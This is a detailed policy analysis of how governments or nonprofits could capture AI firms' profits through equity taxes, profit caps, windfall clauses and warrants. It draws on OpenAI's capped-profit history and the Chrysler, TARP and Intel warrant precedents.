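The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge the tax in court. They could object under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. Forcing a company to hand over half its stock for nothing looks like such a taking.

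The usual reply is that even high taxes are not takings, except in extreme cases. To show that a tax need not be in cash, Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. The precedent has a weakness, because the Court distinguished it in 2015 when it ruled in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* that a federal program taking part of farmers' raisin crops was a taking. The Court reasoned that wild oysters had originally belonged to the state, while the raisins were the farmers' own property.

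Critics of the bill make a similar distinction. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. The bill's findings call AI a "public resource" because it draws on humanity's collective knowledge. A court might accept that as a reason for Congress to tax AI, but it is a much weaker claim than a state's legal ownership of oysters or oil. The sponsors' better argument is that companies would have to pay with newly created shares, so no shareholder would have to surrender any, although each share would be worth half as much.

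The other objection concerns "direct" taxes, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. About 12% of Americans live in California, so the state could owe only about 12% of such a tax, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are all based there. No sensible tax on AI companies could meet that requirement. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes, but probably not a tax on the ownership of property.

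Supporters can answer that the bill imposes an excise, a tax on an activity, which only has to be uniform across the country. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a tax on corporations as an excise on doing business in corporate form, even though Congress measured it by income. The forced separation helps this argument because the taxed company would do only AI business. Opponents can answer that the amount depends on who owns the company rather than what it does. A lab with $250 million in sales and a $100 billion valuation would owe $50 billion in stock. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court deliberately left open whether Congress may tax wealth or holdings without apportionment, so neither side can be confident.

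Letting companies pay in cash might make the tax look less like a seizure, but somebody would then have to value the shares.

### Where the proposals stand

According to the latest official account, from the summer of 2026, no AI lab had given the government a stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks about a 5% stake in OpenAI as very preliminary, and the Congressional Research Service wrote in late August that the White House had released no details of its discussions as of July. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* concluded that the government would probably never get a stake, though its reporter did not expect Trump to drop the idea soon.

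Sanders's bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. In mid-August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed one sponsor and no further action. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* had called the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

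## Profit caps and windfall clauses

A 10% shareholding pays something in every outcome, including ordinary ones in which the public has little need of extra money. Under a profit cap, the public is paid only in outcomes above the investors' limit. In the example of the imaginary firm, a right to all value above $9,000 billion pays $5,000 billion in extreme success, which has a 1% chance, and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is $50 billion, the same as that of 10% of the shares.

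The limit determines how much the right is worth. In the last column of the table, the chance of extreme success is 2% instead of 1%, and the chance of failure is correspondingly lower.

| Limit | Payment in great success | Payment in extreme success | Expected value | Expected value at a 2% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 1,500 | 13,500 | 270 | 405 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 13,000 | 220 | 350 |
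| 5,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 90 | 180 |
| 9,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 13,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |

If the chance of extreme success doubles, the right above 9,000 doubles in value, while a 10% shareholding rises only from 50 to 64. If extreme success were worth 9,000 instead of 14,000, the shares would still pay 900 in that outcome, but the right would pay nothing.

If outcomes follow a Pareto distribution with minimum m and exponent a, the share of the expected value that lies above a limit K is (m/K)^(a−1)/a. With a limit of 100 times the firm's expected value, that share is about 4% when a is 1.5, 23% when a is 1.2 and 45% when a is 1.1. These figures are too high for a firm that is already large, because world output limits how much it can grow, and 100 times OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is $85 trillion. A 100-fold limit matters in practice only for money invested while a firm is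 small.

The right above 9,000 is the most concentrated insurance against falling wages of the claims considered so far. If household consumption falls by a quarter in extreme success, the right is worth about 158 to the household, compared with 80 for the shares and 51 for cash. It would pay about $14,700 per American, compared with $4,100 from the shares. If consumption doubles instead, the right is worth only about 3.

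A profit cap also gives a firm's owners conflicting interests. Suppose investors can receive at most 9,000 and the public receives anything above that. The firm is worth exactly 9,000, and its managers can bet everything on a project with an even chance of producing 20,000 or nothing. The bet raises the firm's expected value to 10,000, but it cuts the investors' average payment from 9,000 to 4,500 and raises the public's from 0 to 5,500. Ordinary shareholders would all gain or lose together, but under a cap, investors near their limit want caution while whoever receives the remainder wants risk. This is awkward if the recipient is a charity whose purpose is safety.

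### OpenAI's cap

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a cap in March 2019, when it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, with these rules:

1. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter ahead of their own returns.
2. OpenAI negotiated a limit in advance with each investor. For the first round it was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples later.
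3. Investors and employees could receive payouts up to their limits, and the nonprofit owned everything beyond that.
4. Only a minority of board members could have a financial stake, and those members could not vote on payouts.

The nonprofit also received a capped stake in return for assets it had transferred to the company, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general.

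A cap of 100 times the investment is less generous than it sounds, because an investor who has a 1% chance of being paid in full and otherwise loses everything only breaks even on average. The University of Michigan, an early investor, put in $20 million with a target of $2 billion, according to The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*. OpenAI could offer less as its prospects improved. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post that collects the public evidence, quotes Sam Altman saying in 2021 that the limit was in "single digits now". Microsoft invested about $13 billion and had a target of $92 billion, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from court documents. That is about 7 times its investment, so Microsoft would have broken even on average with a 14% chance of being paid in full.

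But the nonprofit was entitled to the remainder only after everyone else had reached their limits, and a low multiple on a large investment adds more to the total than a high multiple on a small one. Michigan's limit added $2 billion and Microsoft's $92 billion. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported testimony by David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, that the limits in the 2023 agreement totaled $275 billion. The nonprofit's own capped stake accounted for $6.08 billion of this, about 2%.

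Schizer testified for Elon Musk, who had sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. No other public source confirms the total. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Compass Lexecon (2026), a consulting firm that worked for OpenAI on the case. The jury did not decide whether the terms were fair.

If the $275 billion figure is right, the nonprofit's claim had a realistic chance of paying out. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, so the limit was about 1.75 times the company's value, excluding any limits agreed with later investors. Applying the same ratio to the example gives a limit of 875. A right to everything above that has an expected value of about 233, nearly half the firm's value.

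### A limit that rises 20% a year

In November 2023, The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reported that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged the change when the post on the profit cap appeared. Evidence of the change emerged at the 2026 trial in a memo written for Microsoft's board in January 2023. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'* reported that the memo combined the $92 billion target with a 20% yearly increase starting in 2025.

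An amount that grows by 20% a year doubles in 3.8 years and is about 6.2 times as large after ten (1.2^10). The table assumes every investor's limit rose at this rate and OpenAI paid nothing out in the meantime. The last column applies the same growth to the limit of 875 in the example.

| Years of increases | Microsoft's limit | All limits in the 2023 agreement | Value of the public's right in the example |
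| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 92 | 275 | 233 |
| 4 | 191 | 570 | 139 |
| 10 | 570 | 1,703 | 86 |
| 16 | 1,701 | 5,084 | 0 |

After sixteen years, the limit in the example exceeds 14,000, so the public receives nothing even in the case of extreme success. Luciano-Adams reported that Microsoft's limit would also rise with inflation. At 2% inflation, it would be about 7.5 times as high after ten years of increases.

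Investors had a reasonable case for some increase, because a fixed limit loses value while they wait. At a 10% discount rate, $92 billion paid in ten years is worth about $35 billion today. Raising the limit by 10% a year would have fully compensated for the delay. Raising it by 20% a year makes the payment in ten years worth about $220 billion today, more than twice the original limit. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the return in court by saying that the $92 billion could have been zero. That is a good argument for a high limit, but the 7-fold multiple already compensated for that risk before any annual increase.

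### The Windfall Clause

An investor has to accept a profit cap when buying into a firm, but any existing AI firm could make the promise described in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019). *The Windfall Clause* proposes that firms promise to donate a rising share of their profits if those profits ever became enormous compared with the world economy. Its illustrative schedule works like an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit within its bracket. The dollar amounts in the table are based on today's world output of about $115 trillion a year.

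| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Yearly profit today | Share donated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.1% | Below $115 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $115 billion to $1.15 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.15 trillion to $11.5 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $11.5 trillion | 50% |

The 1% payments are meant to show, before much money is at stake, that the firm intends to keep its word and that the arrangement works. The firm keeps at least half of every additional dollar, so it always gains by earning more, whereas investors who have reached a profit cap keep none of any further profit.

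O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the cost with a firm that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The firm owes 1% of the profit in the second bracket, or $24 billion, and 20% of the $2.32 trillion above it, or $464 billion, for a total of $488 billion, about a tenth of its profit. They then suppose that a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching that profit and would owe this sum every year afterward. Discounted at about 10% a year, the promise has an expected cost of $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor, Gilead Sciences, gave in cash in 2015. The estimate is sensitive to the discount rate, and a rate of exactly 10% gives roughly $1 billion.

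The legal argument also rests mainly on the low expected cost. American directors must act in the corporation's interests, but courts defer to their judgment about what those interests are and have upheld charitable gifts because goodwill benefits the company. Courts judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. Zuckerberg later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been an absurd salary for running a company of that size, but the options were reasonable pay when the board granted them.

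A windfall clause becomes harder to defend in court the longer a board waits to sign it. Directors who signed when enormous profits were almost certain would be giving away hundreds of billions of dollars, and a shareholder could plausibly call that a breach of duty.

If the imaginary firm earned the 14,000 of extreme success over about twelve years, it would stay in the schedule's 1% bracket and donate about 10 a year, or 126 in total, compared with 1,400 from the 10% shareholding. If it earned the same amount in four years, it would donate about 1,920, because the schedule applies to each year separately. The clause therefore collects much more when earnings come quickly, and a version meant to replace a 10% stake would need higher rates or lower brackets.

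O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing such profits might be better overall, but the clause needs only the agreement of individual firms, not of a political majority. A fund under the clause could also pay people in countries that have no AI industry to tax, whereas a tax on an American lab would mostly benefit Americans.

### How a pledge changes a race

Firms that compete to build transformative AI may neglect safety in order to win. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge to an earlier mathematical model of such a race. The model has these assumptions:

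1. Each firm has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, which measures how fast it could build the AI without precautions.
2. Each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. This is the probability of avoiding disaster if that firm wins. Safety slows the firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
3. A disaster leaves every firm with 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. The number e, called enmity, measures how bad it is to lose to a rival, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as disaster.

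When firms know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second firm. If e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60%.

Now suppose that every firm has pledged to give away a fraction τ of the prize, and that firms value each donated unit at 1 − d. Losing is then less bad for a firm, because part of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins. Enmity falls to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd), which makes the leader choose more safety. If d is 0.2 and firms pledge half the prize, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Its expected payoff also rises, from 0.40 to 0.65, because the lower risk of destroying the prize more than makes up for the prize being smaller. A pledge of about 65% is enough for full safety.

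In Bova and colleagues' standard case, with two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, disaster happens about 23% of the time without a pledge and never if firms pledge the whole prize. Before they know who is ahead, both firms gain from such a pledge if d is below about 0.4. With five firms, the risk without a pledge is about 45%, and firms would accept a pledge with d as high as 0.67. Firms gain more by signing when the race is more dangerous.

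Bova and colleagues also conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, but their formulas imply that the leader often would. A leader whose lead is at least e is already fully safe, so the pledge only costs it money. This happens in 56% of races in the standard case. If d is 0.2, a leader that had pledged the whole prize would prefer no pledge in 64% of races. Most of these leaders would be fully safe anyway, so a broken pledge would usually not cause a disaster, but the public would lose the pledged money in races that one firm was winning easily.

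The effect on safety also depends on the size of the pledge. Under the schedule O'Keefe and colleagues propose, the firm in their example gives away about a tenth of its profit. In the race with a lead of 0.2, a pledge of that size raises safety only from 0.40 to 0.44.

The model also assumes a single winner and a pledge that takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a lab in a country that refused to take part would block the whole arrangement.

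### Keeping a cheap promise

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, the pledge has an expected cost of $649 million when the firm signs it, but the firm would owe $488 billion a year if the pledge came due. A skeptic can say a company would sign for the good publicity and perhaps to head off a tax. O'Keefe and colleagues leave room for taxes, although they also suggest excusing a firm from part of its pledge if the combined burden became too heavy. Supporters reply that the low expected cost is the reason to ask now, while several firms might win and none expects to pay. This is a persuasive argument for how to get signatures, but it doesn't give the eventual winner a reason to pay.

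A firm can also keep its profits below the threshold. A lab that spends all its income on research and computing power reports no profit, so it owes nothing under the clause. A firm could also split up. At today's level of world output, a firm with profits equal to 5% of that output would owe about $930 billion a year, but ten firms with 0.5% each would owe $46 billion in total. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that careful drafting can close many such gaps, for example by counting all companies under common ownership together and adding up profits over many years. They concede that no clause can stop a firm that deliberately ignores it.

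Reinvestment is less of a threat to a profit cap, because the public still owns everything above the cap when the money is paid out. OpenAI's investors accepted from the start that they might never be paid. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for one of OpenAI's investment vehicles, opens with a notice that the company may reinvest all its cash flow in research. But the public loses a great deal if the cap rises faster than the reinvested money grows. Suppose a firm is worth 1,000 and its investors' caps total 275, which leaves 725 for the public. If the firm reinvests everything at 10% a year for ten years while the caps rise by 20% a year, it will be worth 2,594 and the public will get 891. At a 10% discount rate, that is worth only about 344 today.

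OpenAI dropped its profit cap before the nonprofit received any returns above the limits. Its 2019 announcement said the company "may update our implementation as the world changes". OpenAI first agreed to the 20% increases and then, in October 2025, replaced the capped interests with what its *Our structure* calls conventional equity. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that such limits will keep failing because people with large stakes in a lab's future profits push it to maximize them.

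OpenAI's explanation is that the cap made it too hard to raise money. It told California's attorney general in a letter that many potential investors declined to take part in recent rounds because the company could not offer ordinary shares, and that those who did invest made their money conditional on a change. OpenAI wrote the letter to defend its restructuring, but the complaint is plausible if the cap's limit is low. An investor who wants a claim worth 100 on the imaginary firm needs 20% of it if there is no cap. With a limit of 9,000, the investors' part is worth 450, so the same claim takes 22% of that part. With a limit of 875, it takes 37%. The higher limit costs investors no more than giving the public a tenth of the shares would.

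Secrecy made OpenAI's cap easier to change. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) pointed out that the company had still not disclosed the details of its caps when it abolished them, so outsiders could not work out what the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps was worth. The statement came from Not For Private Gain, a group of former OpenAI staff and advocates who had opposed the company's plans. A firm could instead publish its caps and give the right to the excess profits to a body with separate directors, and it would need that body's consent for any change. Investors would then know from the start that they could not bargain the limit away, and would pay less for their shares.

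## Warrants

A warrant can also concentrate the public's payments in the best outcomes, but unlike a profit cap it puts no ceiling on what investors can earn. It has four terms:

1. The number of shares the holder can get.
2. The price the holder pays for them, which may be zero.
3. The trigger, which is the condition for getting them.
4. The expiry date, after which the right disappears.

The price the holder pays for the shares usually acts as the trigger, but if the shares are free, the contract needs a separate trigger, such as the firm reaching twice its current value.

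Someone who buys a share can lose the whole price if the firm fails. A warrant holder who has not yet paid anything has nothing to lose, but gains nothing below the trigger. The table compares three warrants on the imaginary firm with claims from earlier sections, again in billions of dollars. Each has an expected value of 50.

| Claim | Failure | Ordinary success | Great success | Extreme success |
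| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of the shares | 5 | 50 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Free shares, 15.6% of the firm, trigger 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 313 | 2,188 |
| Free shares, 35.7% of the firm, trigger 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 18.5% of the firm, bought at today's price | 0 | 0 | 278 | 2,500 |
| Everything above 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

The firm passes 1,000, twice today's value, only in great and extreme success. Those outcomes contribute 180 and 140 to its expected value, or 320 in total, so a warrant with a threshold of 1,000 must give the holder 15.6% of the firm to have an expected value of 50. Only extreme success takes the firm past 5,000, ten times today's value, so a warrant with that threshold must give the holder 35.7%. Both percentages are measured after the new shares are issued. If the firm has 1 billion shares, it must issue another 185 million to give the holder 15.6%, or 556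 million to give 35.7%.

The warrant that triggers at 5,000 and the profit cap's right to everything above 9,000 pay the same here, but only because extreme success is worth exactly 14,000. If it were worth 9,000, the warrant would pay 3,214 and the right nothing. If it were worth 28,000, the warrant would pay 10,000 and the right 19,000.

### Pricing a warrant

The standard way to price a warrant is the Black–Scholes formula, which economists published in 1973 for options, the rights to buy existing shares:

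value = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

S is the share price today, K the price at which the warrant lets the holder buy a share, T the number of years to expiry, r the interest rate and σ the volatility of the share price. The first term is the average value of the shares, counting only the cases in which the holder uses the warrant. The second is the average amount the holder pays in those cases. N(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x, d₁ = (ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T) / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T. Valuers then correct for dilution.

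Volatility is the hardest number to choose when valuing a warrant. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *TARP Repayments, Including the Repurchase of Stock Warrants* (2009) gives the example of a one-year warrant to buy a $100 share for $150, which is worth $1.59 if volatility is 30% a year and $10.91 if it is 60%. The Panel, which Congress created to monitor the 2008 bank rescue, valued the government's bank warrants in July 2009. Its estimates ranged from $4.7 billion to $12.3 billion, and volatility was the only assumption it varied.

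The holder pays nothing for free shares, so the second term is zero and K equals the trigger. The next table applies the formula to the imaginary firm, assuming no interest and a trigger tested only at the end of five years.

| Trigger | Part of the firm | Value in the example | Formula, 60% volatility | Formula, 80% volatility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 15.6% | 50 | 44 | 54 |
| 5,000 | 35.7% | 50 | 26 | 62 |
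| 13,000 | 35.7% | 50 | 7 | 32 |

At 60% volatility, the formula slightly undervalues the warrant with the nearest trigger and greatly undervalues the one with the most distant trigger. At 80%, it overvalues the two warrants with nearer triggers and still undervalues the third. This happens because option models assume a thin tail. The formula handles moderately good outcomes well, and a warrant with a near trigger gets much of its value from those, but a warrant with a distant trigger gets all its value from the tail.

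The error can help or hurt the public. Suppose a government and a firm use the formula at 60% to design a warrant worth 50 with a trigger of 5,000. Under the formula, the warrant must cover 68% of the firm, but a warrant that size is worth about 95 in the example. If the public instead already holds the 35.7% warrant and sells it back at the formula's price, it gets 26 for a claim worth 50.

### Chrysler, 1980 to 1983

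The American government's first well-known warrants came from the carmaker Chrysler, which was close to bankruptcy in 1979. The Congressional Research Service's *Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979* (2008) describes how the government guaranteed $1.2 billion of the company's loans. In return, the government received warrants for 14.4 million shares at $13 each, valid until the end of 1990, when the stock was selling for about $5. Chrysler repaid the loans in 1982, and by September 1983 its shares sold for more than $28.

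Chrysler first asked the government to give up the warrants for nothing. After members of Congress objected, it offered about $250 million, roughly what a holder could have made by exercising them immediately. The Treasury held an auction instead, and Chrysler won with a bid of $311 million. *Lessons for the TARP Warrants from 1983 Chrysler Auction* (Wilson 2009) estimates that the warrants were worth between $314 million and $397 million, so the public received between 78% and 99% of their value. Only five bidders took part, perhaps because each had to bid for all 14.4 million warrants.

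Chrysler's offer did not include the value of waiting to exercise the warrants. With interest rates near 12%, the right to delay paying the $13 exercise price for seven years was worth several dollars a share. Wilson found that each warrant would have been worth $22.82 even with no volatility in the stock price, more than the $21.60 Chrysler paid.

It is debatable whether the government made a profit. It never estimated the cost of the default risk when it guaranteed the loans, so nobody can say whether $311 million was enough to cover it. The Congressional Research Service also notes that limits on imports of Japanese cars helped Chrysler recover and raised prices for American buyers. Part of the public's gain on the warrants may therefore have come from the higher prices the public paid for cars.

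### The bank rescue, 2008 to 2010

Congress required warrants when it approved the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the rescue of American banks, in October 2008. The Treasury bought preferred shares from each listed bank and received warrants to buy ordinary shares worth 15% of that investment, at the average price of the previous twenty trading days. It invested $25 billion in JPMorgan Chase and received ten-year warrants for 88.4 million shares at $42.42 each, a total of $3.75 billion.

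In April 2009, the American Bankers Association wrote to the Treasury asking it to cancel the warrants, according to testimony to Congress that InsuranceNewsNet reproduced. A Wall Street Journal article about the letter described most of the warrants as "essentially worthless" because most bank stocks were trading below the warrants' exercise prices. The witness calculated that the warrants had been worth $8.2 billion at the end of March. A warrant with nine years left can be valuable even if nobody would use it today.

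Banks that repaid the government had a right to buy back their warrants at fair market value, and the first eleven to do so paid $18.7 million. The Congressional Oversight Panel's best estimate of the warrants' value was $28.2 million, so the public got 66% of what they were worth by that estimate. If the Treasury had sold every warrant at that discount, it would have lost about $2.7 billion. The Treasury had been marking its valuations down by up to 50% because the warrants were hard to sell. The Panel doubted that any such discount was justified, since the Treasury could keep the warrants.

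Results improved with the large banks. The table compares the Panel's estimates from early July 2009 with what the Treasury received later that year, in millions of dollars.

| Bank | Panel's best estimate | Amount received | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldman Sachs | 940 | 1,100 | Buyback |
| Morgan Stanley | 870 | 950 | Buyback |
| American Express | 300 | 340 | Buyback |
| Capital One | 140 | 149 | Auction |
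| JPMorgan Chase | 1,020 | 950 | Auction |

Some of the improvement came from the recovery in bank stocks at the time, and some from tougher bargaining. Puvalowski (2010), in *Statement of Kevin R. Puvalowski*, told Congress what an audit by the program's inspector general had found. A Treasury committee had recommended accepting $900 million from Morgan Stanley, but a senior official turned the offer down and got $950 million. The Treasury told American Express almost nothing about its valuation of the company's warrants, which was $280 million, and the company paid $340 million. Smaller banks that learned the Treasury's range tended to bid just enough to be accepted.

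JPMorgan's managers had offered less than $900 million, so the auction brought in more than a private sale would have. But investors paid surprisingly little for a warrant with almost nine years left. Wilson's *The biggest warrant auction in U.S. history* shows that the prices of long-dated warrants implied lower volatility than those of shorter options on the same stocks. For JPMorgan, the auction price implied volatility of 23% a year, compared with 31% for two-year options.

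By the end of 2010 the Treasury had collected $8.1 billion from bank warrants, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Warrant Disposition Report* (2010). Sixteen auctions brought in $5.0 billion and buybacks $3.1 billion. The banks had first bid a total of $1.9 billion for the warrants they bought back, and the Treasury's estimates of those warrants' value ranged from $2.4 billion to $3.0 billion.

The prices were mostly fair, but the Treasury's policy was to sell as soon as practicable, which ended the public's claim early. When the JPMorgan warrants expired in October 2018, the stock was above $100, and the warrants the Treasury had sold for $950 million would have been worth more than $5 billion. Selling also protected the public from losses. The Treasury auctioned its Citigroup warrants in January 2011, and Fortune's *Not all of the government's bailout investments have worked out* (2014)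 found them trading below their auction prices three years later. One group, which gave the right to buy at $178.50 a share when the stock cost $47.93, expired worthless.

### Intel's warrants

When the US government took about a tenth of Intel in August 2025, it also received five-year warrants for 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%, regardless of Intel's share price.

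The government's ordinary shares in Intel were worth about $61 billion at the stock's record price in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November (Phillips 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*). In November the stock was still at about $55, far above the warrants' $20 exercise price. If Intel had already given up its majority of the foundry business, exercising the warrants then would have earned the government roughly $8.5 billion before dilution. Intel has kept its majority, so the warrants have paid nothing.

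These warrants penalize Intel's shareholders if the company sells the factories, which the government regards as important to national security. Discouraging a sale may be sensible, but the warrants don't give the public a share of the firm's success. The option formula can't price them, since their value depends mainly on how likely Intel is to sell, which nobody can estimate from past share prices.

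### Terms that decide whether a warrant pays

A trigger that can be met on any date is worth more than one that counts on a single date. Under the formula's assumptions at 60% volatility, the free shares that trigger at 5,000 are worth 26 if only the last day of the fifth year counts, and 42 if the holder gets them as soon as the firm reaches 5,000. The difference arises because the firm may rise past the trigger and fall back before the last day. But one day of investor excitement can set off an any-date trigger. A warrant on Anthropic with a trigger of $100 a share would have paid out at the stock's first trade in November 2026, at $111.50, although the stock fell below $83 within a week. If only a single date counts, managers can hold back good news until it has passed. An average over several months is harder to manipulate.

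The choice between a trigger based on share price and one based on the company's total value matters most for firms that raise a lot of money. Suppose the imaginary firm has 1 billion shares at $500 each and sells another billion at the same price. The firm is now worth $1,000 billion, twice as much as before, but each share is still worth $500. A warrant triggered by a doubling of the company's value would pay out even though no investor had made money, while one triggered by a doubling of the share price would not. The warrant that the OpenAI Foundation received in 2025 depends on the share price, so fundraising alone cannot trigger it.

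A share price, however, changes whenever a company splits or combines its shares. In 2011 Citigroup replaced every ten shares with one, which raised the stock price from about $4.50 to about $45 overnight. The warrants' exercise price was raised from $17.85 to $178.50 to match. Without that adjustment, worthless warrants would have become very valuable. An ordinary split lowers the share price and, without an adjustment, would push a firm further from its trigger. Contracts usually adjust for splits and dividends, as Intel's does, but they don't always protect the holder when the firm sells new shares cheaply.

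A takeover can end a warrant. If another company buys the imaginary firm for 3,000 in cash, the firm's shares will never reach ten times today's price, even if the business thrives under its new owner. The contract has to require the buyer either to take over the warrant or to pay for the chance that it would have triggered. In the bank rescue, the warrants on Central Jersey Bancorp ended with a payment of $320,000 when a buyer acquired the bank for cash.

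A firm's right to buy back its warrant is also costly to the public, because the firm knows more about its prospects and can choose when to ask. The bankers' association asked for cancellation just after bank stocks had hit bottom. Contracts can also let a firm shrink the public's claim. Thirty-eight banks halved the number of shares under their warrants by raising enough private capital before the end of 2009, which the clause was meant to encourage. A public holder would do better to keep the choice of when to sell, and to sell only after inviting outside bids.

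### Risk, speed and graded triggers

Suppose the imaginary firm has done very well and is certain to be worth 2,000. Its managers can stake everything on a project that has a 10% chance of making it worth 6,000 and otherwise leaves it worthless. The bet would cut the firm's expected value from 2,000 to 600, but the holder of a distant warrant would welcome it.

| Claim, each worth 50 at the start | Value without the bet | Average value with the bet |
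| --- | --- | --- |
| 35.7% of the firm, trigger 5,000 | 0 | 214 |
| 8.3% at each of three triggers: 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 | 167 | 150 |
| 10% of the shares | 200 | 60 |

At 2,000, a holder with a single distant trigger has nothing to protect. A holder with a graded schedule has already been paid something, so it slightly prefers to avoid the bet. But it would still accept a bet with somewhat better odds that an ordinary shareholder would refuse, so grading reduces the problem without removing it.

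An expiry date also gives the warrant holder a reason to hurry. If the firm could pass 5,000 in four years by skipping a long safety review, or in six years by completing it, a holder whose warrant lasts five years would get nothing if the firm completed the review. A later expiry date removes that pressure.

These incentives matter only if the holder can influence the firm. The Treasury agreed not to vote any shares it got from bank warrants, and the Commerce Department must usually vote as Intel's board recommends. But a government can still affect a firm through regulation and contracts, and a nonprofit that controls an AI lab can decide how much risk the lab takes.

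A large single trigger gives the other owners bad incentives too. When the firm's value passes 5,000, their share falls from 100% to 64.3%, worth about 3,214, and they are worse off than before until the firm reaches about 7,780. They would rather sell the firm for 4,900 than let it grow to 7,000. With the three-step schedule, they make up the loss from the last step once the firm reaches about 5,560. Anthropic's planned fund would use steps of only 2% of the shares, so a rise of about 2% after each step would make up for the other owners' loss. A warrant with an exercise price avoids this sudden loss, because the holder pays for the shares and gains only their value above that price.

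## What OpenAI's nonprofit gave up and received in 2025

Until October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit had the right to all profits above the caps on investors' returns. It then gave up that right, along with some of its control over the company, for ordinary shares and a warrant. The warrant, like the right it gave up, pays most in the best outcomes. Because the nonprofit received no cash, the parties needed to know how much of the company's value lay above the caps, rather than the price of the whole company, which the health plans' regulators had needed. OpenAI has not published the figures that would show how much lay above the caps.

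### From about 2% to 26%

Besides the right to profits above the caps, the nonprofit had a direct stake in the capped company, which the press put at about 2% in 2023. OpenAI told California's attorney general in May 2025 that these two claims were the nonprofit's principal charitable assets. But they hardly appear in the accounts of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which listed total assets of only $14.7 million on its tax form for 2024.

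In January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the nonprofit might receive a stake worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that this would be 19% of OpenAI at its October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, and 9% at the $340 billion valuation at which it was then raising money. In February a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, more than three times the reported value of the stake, and the board refused. Musk's bid would also have bought control, and it may have been partly an attempt to obstruct the restructuring, since he ran a rival AI company and was suing OpenAI.

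In the exchange on October 28, 2025, the Foundation received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, valued that stake at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), which makes the whole company worth about $500 billion. Microsoft got roughly 27%, and employees and other investors got the remaining 47%.

Some of the rise from $30 billion to $130 billion came from the company's growth. A stake of 9% to 19% would have been worth about $45–95 billion at the October valuation, so the nonprofit's larger percentage accounts for the remaining $35–85 billion. Nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and pressure from outside groups, probably explain much of that increase in its share.

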